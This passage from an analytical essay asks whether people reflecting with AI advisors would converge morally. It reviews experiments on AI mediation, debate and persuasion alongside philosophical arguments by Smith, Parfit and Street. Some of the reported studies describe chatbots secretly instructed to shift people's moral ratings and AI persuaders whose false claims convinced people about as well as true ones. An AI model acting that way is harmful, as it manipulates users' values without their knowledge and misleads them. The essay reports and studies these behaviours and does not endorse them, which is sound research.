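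The models changed their verdicts most often when they had at first blamed nobody. Retelling or rewording the story changed 54% of those verdicts, but only 9% of the verdicts that blamed the other party. Much of the instability therefore comes from cases where reasonable people might also hesitate, but people most need advice in those cases. On average, any two of the four models gave different verdicts on about 29% of the stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models sided with both parties to a quarrel in nearly half of cases when each party presented its own version. Advisors like these could leave both parties more certain that they were right.

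In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied the reasoning steps of six models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. More than half the time, the models switched ethical frameworks from one step to the next, for example from consequences to duties. Thoughtful people do this too, so switching isn't necessarily a fault, but the less stable chains of reasoning were 1.29 times as vulnerable to persuasive attacks. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which some models systematically chose actions that did not match the moral justification they gave.

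Developers have released stronger models since these stability tests, so the results are weak evidence of what AI will eventually be able to do. But they show that a model can write fluent moral arguments even when its verdicts depend on irrelevant details, so users cannot judge an advisor by how thoughtful it sounds.

### Should people let AI decide?

Wei Dai worries that AI could lead people to false moral conclusions even if it is aligned. It might be incompetent at philosophy while being superhuman at science and engineering, which is plausible if training works best where people can check the answers. It might also corrupt its users' values while doing what they ask. For instance, a man who asks for the best case for a mistaken ideology might receive arguments so persuasive that he adopts it. He would sincerely approve of his new values and might never notice the mistake. Dai would rather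 pause AI development and enhance human intelligence first. He has also suggested that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But this also means that no experiment would reveal their mistakes.

One reply is that humans also go wrong on unfamiliar questions. An AI that matched the best human philosophers on familiar questions would not obviously go wrong more often than they would on unfamiliar ones. It might even simulate careful human deliberation, and so do at least as well as people reflecting without it. This is fair if the alternative is a single philosopher. But people who think separately make different mistakes and can correct one another, whereas a billion people who rely on the same few AI systems could all make the same mistake.

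The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, rather than just advise on them, provided the systems reflect on ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. Such systems could be more virtuous than people, because designers can choose their character, as well as cleverer and faster. People who only consulted them might ignore advice they disliked.

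Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to AI systems that are aligned, good at philosophy, willing to keep revising their values, consistent in their preferences, and intelligent enough for the decisions in question. The systems must also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. They would try to discover and follow any moral truths. If there are none, they would act as a parliament would if its seats were divided according to the moral views people would reach after ideal reflection. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

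Bentham's Bulldog argues against leaving humans in charge with AI as their advisor, because a beginner who could veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would only make his play worse. But we know that Carlsen is better at chess because he wins, and ethics has no comparable test that all sides recognise. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AI with philosophy benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether it surpasses the best humans. These tests could catch bad arguments, but philosophers who disagree about consequentialism would probably also disagree about the wisdom of an AI that defended it.

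Under another of the essay's proposals, governments could require AI models from several companies to agree on a plan before handing over power. This would make it harder for one company to promote its own interests. But it would protect less well against moral error, because models that learned from much the same human writing could make the same mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that building AI with good philosophical judgment is a difficult technical problem, but thinks that even an improved version of Claude would make better decisions than human leaders. This is the stronger part of the case, since it compares AI with real governments and doesn't require anyone to have solved ethics. It is most convincing for decisions that depend on facts. If an AI had predicted the effects of new laws correctly for twenty years, a parliament would have good reason to trust its forecast of how often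 people would abuse a euthanasia law. The AI could not build a similar record on whether a patient's consent makes killing permissible. If parliament let the AI decide that too, the country would have a law, but supporters and opponents of euthanasia would be no closer to agreement.

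## What happens when people discuss and reflect with AI today?

AI can also help people discuss moral and political questions with one another while leaving the decisions to them. Researchers have begun to test this, usually by measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation. Their experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether people's views move closer together when they reflect with AI, and why.

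### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

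About five people, who never talk to each other directly, each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings like ranked ballots. The participants then rank the top drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

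Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have favoured whatever came last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. Participants ranked these lower. They also preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, although the mediators were participants with some training, not professionals.

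People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so the researchers also asked which side each person took before and after the discussions. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides. If four people in a group support a policy and one opposes it, the gap is 60 points. Among 1,692 people in the main experiments, the gap grew by about eight points on average. In one of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

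When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the gap between the two sides grows by 40 points. An average gain of eight points therefore equals one such switch in every five discussions. The effect is modest, but it did not occur among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions. The benefit may come from mediation in general, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement when groups preferred a human mediator's statement.

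Participants reported no change in their views after 60% of the discussions. Yet after two-thirds of the discussions, they chose the group's final statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain this by defining "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement of common ground can even record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Common ground in this sense may be enough to draft a law, but it falls short of moral convergence.

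The review also describes ways approval could mislead. The machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group can receive a misinformed statement that everyone likes. Participants might exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their side. In very large groups, a system that aims for the widest approval might produce bland statements with almost no content.

The evidence most relevant to moral convergence comes from an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Small groups discussed the same nine questions over three weeks. On five of the questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion also shifted in favour of national pride, a higher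 minimum wage and net-zero emissions, but these shifts were smaller or less certain, and opinion on Brexit did not move.

We would expect this if some arguments tend to win people over wherever they are heard. But the groups also shared an AI mediator, and a bias in it could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers looked for this and found no clear link between the slant of the AI's statements and the direction in which groups moved. People can also move in the same direction without reaching agreement. On asylum, the shift took the assembly from a minority in favour to an almost even split.

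### Reflection before discussion

AI could also help people prepare on their own before a group meets. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Each participant read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

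Participants then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot, instructed to stay neutral, that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
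|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, against and neutral before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Fall in the distance between a group's most extreme opinions during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Average change in a person's rating over the whole experiment | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The last two rows are in points on a seven-point scale. Since 17.4% of people changed their rating after watching an irrelevant video, some of the movement is probably inconsistency in how people answer. Using the chatbot raised that share by about 13 percentage points. But over the whole experiment, people who had used it changed their opinions no more than the others did. They made more of their changes before the discussion and fewer during it.

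Differences of opinion narrowed most in the groups that had used the chatbot, though only by about a fifth of a point more than in the groups that had watched the video. The chatbot groups' discussions also scored higher on a standard index of reasoning and respect, with 62% of these groups scoring above the typical video group. This improvement appeared only in groups whose members disagreed to begin with. The AI model that had served as the chatbot also scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages.

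Answering questions alone left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did, which fits a theory in psychology that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe. If that effect persisted, unlimited time to think could drive people apart unless something made them take the other side seriously. The chatbot seems to have helped people do that, since its users reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than either other group did. That advantage was no longer significant by the end of the group discussion.

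### Agreement through reasons and agreement through influence

People agree through reasons when each of them is persuaded by relevant considerations, such as evidence that prison makes people more likely to reoffend, and through influence when something else changes their minds, such as a speaker's fluency or a wish to fit in. Most conversations involve both. A useful test is whether the same process would have led people to the opposite conclusion if someone had steered it that way. If so, their agreement is little evidence of which conclusion is better supported.

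Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above five, and for a stricter view if it was below five.

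People's ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though this comparison includes only 26 people. Ratings of acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further changes were not statistically significant. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they did not notice the persuasion.

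The chatbot in this experiment always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings are partly accidental, and people who give one tend to give a more moderate rating next time, so some of the change could have happened without persuasion. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, because the first ratings in that condition averaged 5.4, already close to the middle. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but it would still have been better to choose the direction of persuasion at random.

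If the effect is real, a chatbot that nudged everyone towards the middle would make a population's moral ratings more alike. Researchers studying convergence who saw only the ratings might conclude that people had reasoned their way to a shared view, when the chatbot's designers had chosen that view.

People can also change their opinions when nobody offers an argument. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people each judged who was at fault in two of 135 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, some saw how certain each side was, and some saw both. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the same conflicts again.

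In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that people changed their verdict or became less confident. Among people who saw how the forum had divided, 15.9% of judgments weakened. The same information made other people more confident. Of the judgments that had room to strengthen, 25.9% did, compared with 8.6% in the control group. People's judgments were more likely to weaken when more of the forum disagreed with them.

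Considering other people's verdicts can be sensible. If 90 out of 100 people who have each thought about a quarrel say you were in the wrong, you have some reason to doubt yourself. But their verdicts are much weaker evidence if most of them copied the first few. Chen and colleagues also found that people in the minority were less likely to waver when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Confident allies could therefore help someone keep an unpopular view, whether or not it is right.

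### How AI out-persuades experts

An advisor can give people reasons and still persuade them for the wrong reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human who argued for it. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

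The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI raised it by another 4.6 points. A later experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person, and AI raised about 21 pence more.

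The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they provided. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

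The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. People responded to what looked like reasons, but they could not tell good reasons from bad ones.

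An honest advisor would remove the false claims, but it could still mislead people by choosing which true claims to present. Someone who hears 37 accurate points in favour of a policy and none against it may become more confident than the evidence justifies. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone had access to the same AI, the companies that build it could sway public debate by deciding which positions it will argue for. People might then converge on views that suited those companies.

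### Debates between language models

Researchers can separate the effects of discussion and reflection more cleanly in language models than in people, because they can give copies of the same model the same question and vary whether the copies see each other's answers. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using three small open models. In each debate, three copies of one model answered a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answered again. In the comparison condition, called reflection, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' responses.

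After twelve rounds of debate, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of separate reflection. Extra thinking therefore produced some agreement, but contact with the other copies produced much more.

Most of this agreement came from the minority giving way. In shorter debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the majority's first answer won 73–83% of the time. This is a problem when the majority is wrong. On questions with a known answer, groups that debated were unanimously wrong more often than groups whose members reflected separately, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. Debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers, and for one of the models that gain was uncertain.

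Batra and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence a group's agreement contains. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right or wrong, three copies count as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. That is three voters if their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0) and one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, three copies counted as only 1.02–1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, so a unanimous group provided hardly more evidence than a single copy. After separate reflection, they counted as 1.70–2.10.

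The researchers also tested whether the models' own reasoning led them to change their answers. They made models answer immediately after reading the other copies' messages, before writing any reasoning. When a model changed its answer in a debate, this immediate answer already matched its later one about half to two-thirds of the time. Much of the written reasoning may therefore have justified a change that had already happened. But seeing the other copies' reasoning influenced the models more than seeing only their answers.

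Larger commercial models have shown a different weakness in moral debates. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 contested Reddit dilemmas. The models were told to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach consensus. When pairs of models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of the dilemmas, while the other two changed theirs in 28–41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 readily followed whichever model had spoken before it. The order of speaking has no bearing on who was to blame, so agreement that depends on it comes from influence.

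When two models that had disagreed reached the same verdict, the values they cited also became 30–60% more similar. Coming to share values may have led them to agree. But if models often settle on an answer before they write their reasons, as the smaller models did, they may have agreed first and cited similar values as a result.

People are probably less ready than language models to abandon a moral conviction after reading two messages. The comparison is still relevant if people come to rely on AI advisors that consult one another. Unanimous advice from a thousand such advisors might be little better as evidence than advice from one. Advisors that worked separately before comparing their answers would give better evidence.

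### Would longer reflection have the same effects?

In the longest follow-up in these experiments, 2,782 of the people in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues rated their political attitudes again five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore did little lasting damage to people's independence, but any sound arguments they had heard had also mostly lost their effect. People who consulted an advisor every day might not have time to return to their earlier views between conversations.

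Short experiments can understate or overstate how much people would come to agree. A 15-minute discussion may not reveal a weak pull towards agreement like the one in the random-walk example. But the eight-point gain from the Habermas Machine may come from clearing up simple misunderstandings, which people could run out of after a few conversations. Repeating the exercise with the same groups for a year would help show whether agreement keeps growing.

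Another limitation is that opinions about prisons or Medicaid combine factual beliefs with values, so people who changed their minds may have revised only their expectations of what a policy would do. None of the experiments picked out people who accepted the same facts and still disagreed, like the two people who dispute whether a patient's consent makes killing permissible.

These experiments also did not test the kind of advisor that optimists have in mind, one whose task is to help someone find the best answer to a moral question and tell them frankly what it is. Developers trained the Habermas Machine to win approval, and researchers instructed the other systems to persuade people or to stay neutral. People might respond differently to the advisor optimists imagine, particularly if it had earned their trust on other subjects.

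Even with such an advisor, researchers could not score the results for moral accuracy, since there are no agreed correct answers in ethics. But they could run a version of the test on real people that an advisor might run on simulated ones. They could assign people with opposing views to advisors from different companies, randomize the order of the arguments, and let the groups reflect for months without contact. If people reached the same view regardless of their starting view, their advisor, and the order of the arguments, influence would be a much less plausible explanation, though they might still agree only because human minds are alike.

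## If there are moral truths, would reflecting people agree on them?

Suppose people reached the same moral view, whatever they started out believing and whichever advisor they consulted. A moral realist could explain this much as we explain agreement in arithmetic, by saying that there was a right answer and people found it. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted this kind of explanation. In a passage that Hassan quotes, he accepts that all humans might come to share an ethical outlook, but denies that the way things are would have guided them to it, as it can guide scientists. Realists who expect convergence therefore need to say what would cause it. Michael Smith and Derek Parfit made two of the most ambitious attempts.

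### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Smith's appeal to moral history was part of a larger argument in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), which he reassesses in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024). He began with the claim that you have a reason to do whatever you would want yourself to do if your desires were beyond rational criticism. Your desires would meet that standard only if you knew all the relevant facts, vividly imagined what each outcome would be like, and had desires that fit together. For example, if a man wants to relieve hunger in his own town but not in the next one, and can name no difference between them that matters to him, he is under rational pressure to widen his concern or give it up.

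Two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things. Smith thought their desires would then be arbitrary, and that arbitrary desires can't justify anything. He therefore added that a desire gives people reasons only if every possible fully rational being would share it. Even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that would be an accident, because other beings could have wanted something else.

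Smith expected fully rational beings to agree because he thought arguments change desires as well as beliefs. A rational person who becomes convinced that animal suffering is bad will come to want there to be less of it. He expected people's beliefs about what is desirable to converge as religion declined and people got better at critical thinking, and he expected their desires to follow.

Critics have disputed every step of this argument. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, denies that we have reason to do what we would want to do if we were fully rational. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, denies that having a reason requires everyone to agree. His liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, even if other rational people prefer vanilla. He also finds it absurd that nobody would have a reason to avoid pain unless the desires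 of all rational beings converged.

Smith answered the objection about tastes by treating them as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a bar that serves good wine. But Sobel points out that people also have ideals, which they want to live up to even if their desires change. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.

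A wish to leave a galaxy wild is probably an ideal in this sense, since someone who has it would not be satisfied by a drug that made her stop caring. Smith's convergence would require all rational beings to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this demand for unanimity leaves Smith without a good reply to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, who might reason perfectly well and still have no wish to stop.

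Smith now rejects his own argument that rational beings would converge. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. (Contractualists base morality on principles that people could justify to one another.) Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a consistent view. If one of them started from bad premises, careful reasoning will only have produced bad conclusions, a problem Smith calls "garbage-in, garbage-out".

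To say whether Shinger or Shcanlon is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know whose premises are credible. We can't define credible premises as the ones that lead to moral truth, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to show that there are moral truths. In 1994 Smith tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he calls his attempt "a failure" because he could not identify them without assuming which conclusions were right. The same problem arises for the two people who disagree about whether a patient's consent makes killing permissible. An advisor could check their reasoning but would have no neutral way to check their premises.

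Smith has since made a more modest argument from what it is to be an agent. Agents act to satisfy their desires, so he thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do. They are more reliable if they don't sabotage their own later plans and other agents don't obstruct them. He concludes that every ideal agent would want all agents to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with them. Apart from that, ideal agents could live as they liked.

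Even if this argument succeeds, it establishes far less than full convergence. Smith admits that it leaves the content and weight of the two shared aims extremely vague, and that people may have to settle them by agreeing on social rules. Ideal agents could all want to help and not to interfere, yet disagree about how many people should exist or whether to build minds that enjoy serving.

Smith's ideal agents also converge partly by definition, since he counts nobody as ideal without these two desires. Sobel had noted that anyone can guarantee convergence by refusing to call people rational until they reach the approved conclusions. Smith gives a reason for his definition, but real people could reflect for a million years with perfect advice and still not become his ideal agents.

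### Are rival theories climbing the same mountain?

Parfit feared that if the most capable moral thinkers disagreed deeply, perhaps nothing mattered. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to show that they disagree less deeply than they seem to. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes the result as the "Triple Theory", which holds that the best forms of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism coincide. Rule consequentialists follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Parfit's Kantians follow the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept, and his contractualists follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

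*Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) sets out the main steps of Parfit's argument, which a simple case can illustrate. A lifeboat has time to reach either one stranded woman or five stranded men, and people are choosing a rule for such cases. The rule consequentialist chooses the rule of saving the larger number because it has the best results. The Kantian chooses a rule that everyone could rationally accept. The five men could not rationally accept a rule of saving the one. The woman has strong reasons to want to live, but Parfit thinks she also has strong impartial reasons to want the better outcome, so she could rationally accept a rule under which she dies. Saving the larger number is then the only rule that everyone could rationally accept, so the Kantian chooses it too. Very probably nobody could reasonably reject it either, so the contractualist also chooses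 it.

The argument depends on the claim about the woman. Critics deny that impartial reasons are always strong enough to make such a sacrifice rational, and the claim is even harder to accept if the one person in danger is her child. Philosophers from all three traditions also object that Parfit misrepresents their theory and reaches agreement by favouring one of the other two.

Parfit wrote that the three groups "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann is willing to grant that they agree about which acts are right, but says they would still disagree about why. Consequentialists think it is right to save the five because of the results, and Kantians because everyone could will the rule. Baumann compares them to scientists whose theories fit all the same evidence but give incompatible explanations. Philosophers have used such cases to argue against realism in science, and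 he thinks a similar argument threatens Parfit's realism in ethics.

Disagreement about why acts are right or wrong might do little harm in practice, since people who agreed about every act would build the same future. A more serious problem is that the Triple Theory refers to the best results but doesn't specify what makes a result good. Hedonists and their opponents could both accept the theory but choose different rules because they rank outcomes differently. Parfit also left out virtue ethics.

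Parfit thought it too early to be discouraged by disagreement. In an earlier book, which Sobel quotes, he argued that belief in gods had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality, so non-religious ethics was still very young. Sobel replies that this weakens the historical case for convergence, because much of past moral agreement relied on religious authority.

In *On What Matters*, Parfit expected people to agree on most moral questions if they knew the facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He added that the possibility of disagreement in ideal conditions would be a much weaker challenge than actual deep disagreement. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) objects that he only asserts this, and asks what new evidence actual opponents provide. The objection is a good one, because if an opposing view could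 survive perfect reflection, it may be only luck that nobody holds it. Advanced AI would also make this distinction between possible and actual disagreement less important, because an advisor that could simulate ideal reflection millions of times would turn many possible disagreements into actual ones.

### What could pull minds towards the truth?

Neither Smith nor Parfit identifies anything that would lead Shinger and Shcanlon to agree. Forethought suggests that the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or that people might discover what is valuable through their own experiences. Either influence would come from the world rather than from human nature, so it could affect minds that began with very different values.

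As Hassan explains, the moral realist Michael Huemer thinks people can learn moral truths by reason alone, much as they learn mathematical ones, if they overcome their biases. In mathematics, for example, nobody can observe that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but almost anyone who follows Euclid's proof accepts the result, whatever they believed before.

Mathematicians can agree on what has been proved because they share axioms and rules of proof. A moral argument usually needs a premise such as "pain is equally bad whoever feels it", and someone who rejects that premise has not made a logical mistake. There might be moral proofs from premises that everyone accepts, which humans have missed because they are as bad at philosophy as Bostrom suspects. If so, superintelligent advisors could greatly increase agreement by finding those proofs.

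The appeal to experience is more unusual. Forethought describes a view called "meta-ethical hedonism", on which goodness is a property of conscious experiences. People have direct access to this property, which makes them more likely to believe that the experience is good. On this view, a woman who thinks pleasure is worthless might change her mind after feeling great bliss, without hearing any argument, because she has felt its value. An alien or a digital mind that had the same experience would be inclined to agree.

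If the value of a future were also just the total well-being in it, people might create something close to the best future by looking for the best experiences for themselves. Forethought thinks both assumptions have some merit but that nobody should be confident in either.

The view is most convincing about agony, since people in agony rarely doubt that it is bad. But feeling that one's own experience is good or bad doesn't show that only experiences matter, that a stranger's bliss matters as much as one's own, or that ten billion happy people are better than one billion. Most philosophers would refuse to enter the experience machine, even though they know what pleasure feels like. The feeling of value might also mislead people, since a drug could presumably make someone feel that staring at a wall was the best thing in the world.

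### Did evolution point people in the wrong direction?

People begin their reflection with intuitions that natural selection helped to shape. Most people think they should care for their children, return favours and avoid injury, and ancestors with these attitudes probably left more descendants. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street used this evolutionary influence to pose what she called a Darwinian dilemma for realists, who hold that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists must say whether those truths had anything to do with how our moral intuitions evolved.

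Evolution pushed people towards whatever attitudes helped their ancestors reproduce. If moral truths had no influence on that process, those attitudes would be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection might not correct the errors, because people test each intuition against other intuitions that evolution also shaped.

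The alternative is that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths, which Street regards as a poor scientific hypothesis. Parents who feel that they must feed their children will raise more of them whether or not it is true that they must, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation of why parents feel this way. The truth does help explain our beliefs about predators, since ancestors who failed to notice a nearby tiger were likely to be killed by it.

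David Enoch, a realist, replies that evolved attitudes could match moral truths even though neither influenced the other. If survival is generally good, and evolution selected for attitudes that promote survival, those attitudes will tend to promote something good. Critics object that Enoch assumes one moral truth, that survival is good, to show that people can know moral truths. Realists can answer that scientists who study whether eyesight is reliable also have to use their eyes.

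That answer is fair, but Enoch's argument may also support intuitions that conflict with ours. Charles Darwin imagined that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These creatures could also argue that their intuitions promote survival, that survival is good, and that their intuitions are therefore roughly right.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer realists a different reply, which is to distrust the intuitions evolution explains well and keep those it explains badly. They think natural selection is unlikely to have favoured the belief that a stranger's well-being matters as much as one's own, so they attribute it to reason. If they are right, people who reflected well might discard many of their other intuitions and converge on an impartial ethics. But the belief in impartiality could also come from evolved sympathy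 combined with a liking for consistency, in which case it would be no more trustworthy than the other intuitions.

Street's argument is compatible with humans agreeing about morality. Evolution gave them many of the same intuitions, which could make agreement easier. But if she is right, their agreement would be poor evidence that they had found moral truths that don't depend on human attitudes.

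### Could there be moral truths that people never find?

A moral realist doesn't have to expect agreement. Smith accepts Sarah McGrath's point that some versions of moral realism don't require convergence. Most realists think people can know at least some moral truths, but Hassan notes that this is not essential to realism. There is a fact about how many dinosaurs were alive at a particular moment, though no amount of thought will reveal it. Similarly, there might be an undiscoverable fact about exactly how much joy outweighs a given amount of suffering.

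Hassan adds that a single permanent disagreement, such as whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity, would not undermine realism. It could still prevent people from agreeing on what to do with billions of galaxies, if a small difference in how they weigh two goods leads them to prefer very different futures.

Some people may start out with very low confidence in the correct moral view, but with a superintelligent advisor, this is not by itself a serious obstacle to finding the truth. Suppose a person hears independent arguments for the correct view, each of which should double the odds she gives it. If she starts out 50% confident, ten arguments will make her about 99.9% confident. If she starts at one in a billion, ten arguments will raise her confidence only to about one in a million. She will need thirty to reach 50%, but a superintelligent advisor could supply that many in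 an afternoon.

It becomes one when people disagree about what the arguments show. Suppose an advisor points out that utilitarianism could require a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Shcanlon counts this against utilitarianism. Shinger, who trusts the theory more than his intuitions about unusual cases, counts it against the intuition. More examples like this could leave both of them more confident and further apart. To bring them together, an advisor would have to show one of them that he was weighing evidence wrongly, and they may disagree about that for the same reasons.

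### What should Bob tell his AI?

A realist who asks an aligned AI to find the truth also has to explain what it should look for. A critic of realism illustrates this problem with a fictional dialogue. Bob, a moral realist, has built an aligned superintelligence and asks it to do the most good. The AI offers to work out what Bob would value if he had ample time to think and could talk to the best philosophers in history. Bob refuses, because this would only reveal his own preferences, which might be biased. He wants the AI to do what is good in a sense that can't be defined in terms of preferences or any other non-moral facts.

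Parfit shared the concern behind Bob's demand, which may sound pedantic. In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Schroeder quotes Parfit's claim that he and the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross would have wasted much of their lives if moral truths were reducible.

The AI answers that Bob's request doesn't give it enough guidance. An example that everyone accepts, such as that people have a reason to avoid agony, wouldn't help, because a subjectivist accepts it too and so it doesn't show what makes Bob's kind of goodness different. If Bob offers a disputed example, such as that people have a reason to create new happy people, the AI cannot tell what would make one side right. The AI can set out the options clearly, but someone still has to make judgment calls, and Bob doesn't want the answer to depend on anybody's judgment.

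The AI estimates that there is about a 0.2% chance that it is wrong about irreducible goodness in a way that would matter to a fully informed Bob. Bob tells it to act on that chance. The AI warns him that it might then use most of the universe's resources on further inquiry, or on maximising something like complexity or entropy. Bob considers insisting that goodness must be connected to the well-being of sentient creatures, but realises that he would then be relying on his own intuitions after all.

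The story is unfair in one respect, because its author decided in advance that the AI would find Bob's idea meaningless, and a real superintelligence might not. People can also investigate things they can't yet define. They investigated water long before anyone knew it was H₂O, but they had plenty of samples and could test other liquids against them. Bob has few examples of goodness that everyone accepts, and no test for the disputed cases.

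Realists who can say where to look for moral truths are in a better position than Bob. A meta-ethical hedonist could ask the AI to study joy and suffering, and Huemer could ask it to search for self-evident premises. But each would have taken a side in a philosophical dispute before the AI started work. Two realists who gave their AIs different instructions might get different answers, even if both AIs did exactly what their users intended.

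### How strange could the truth be?

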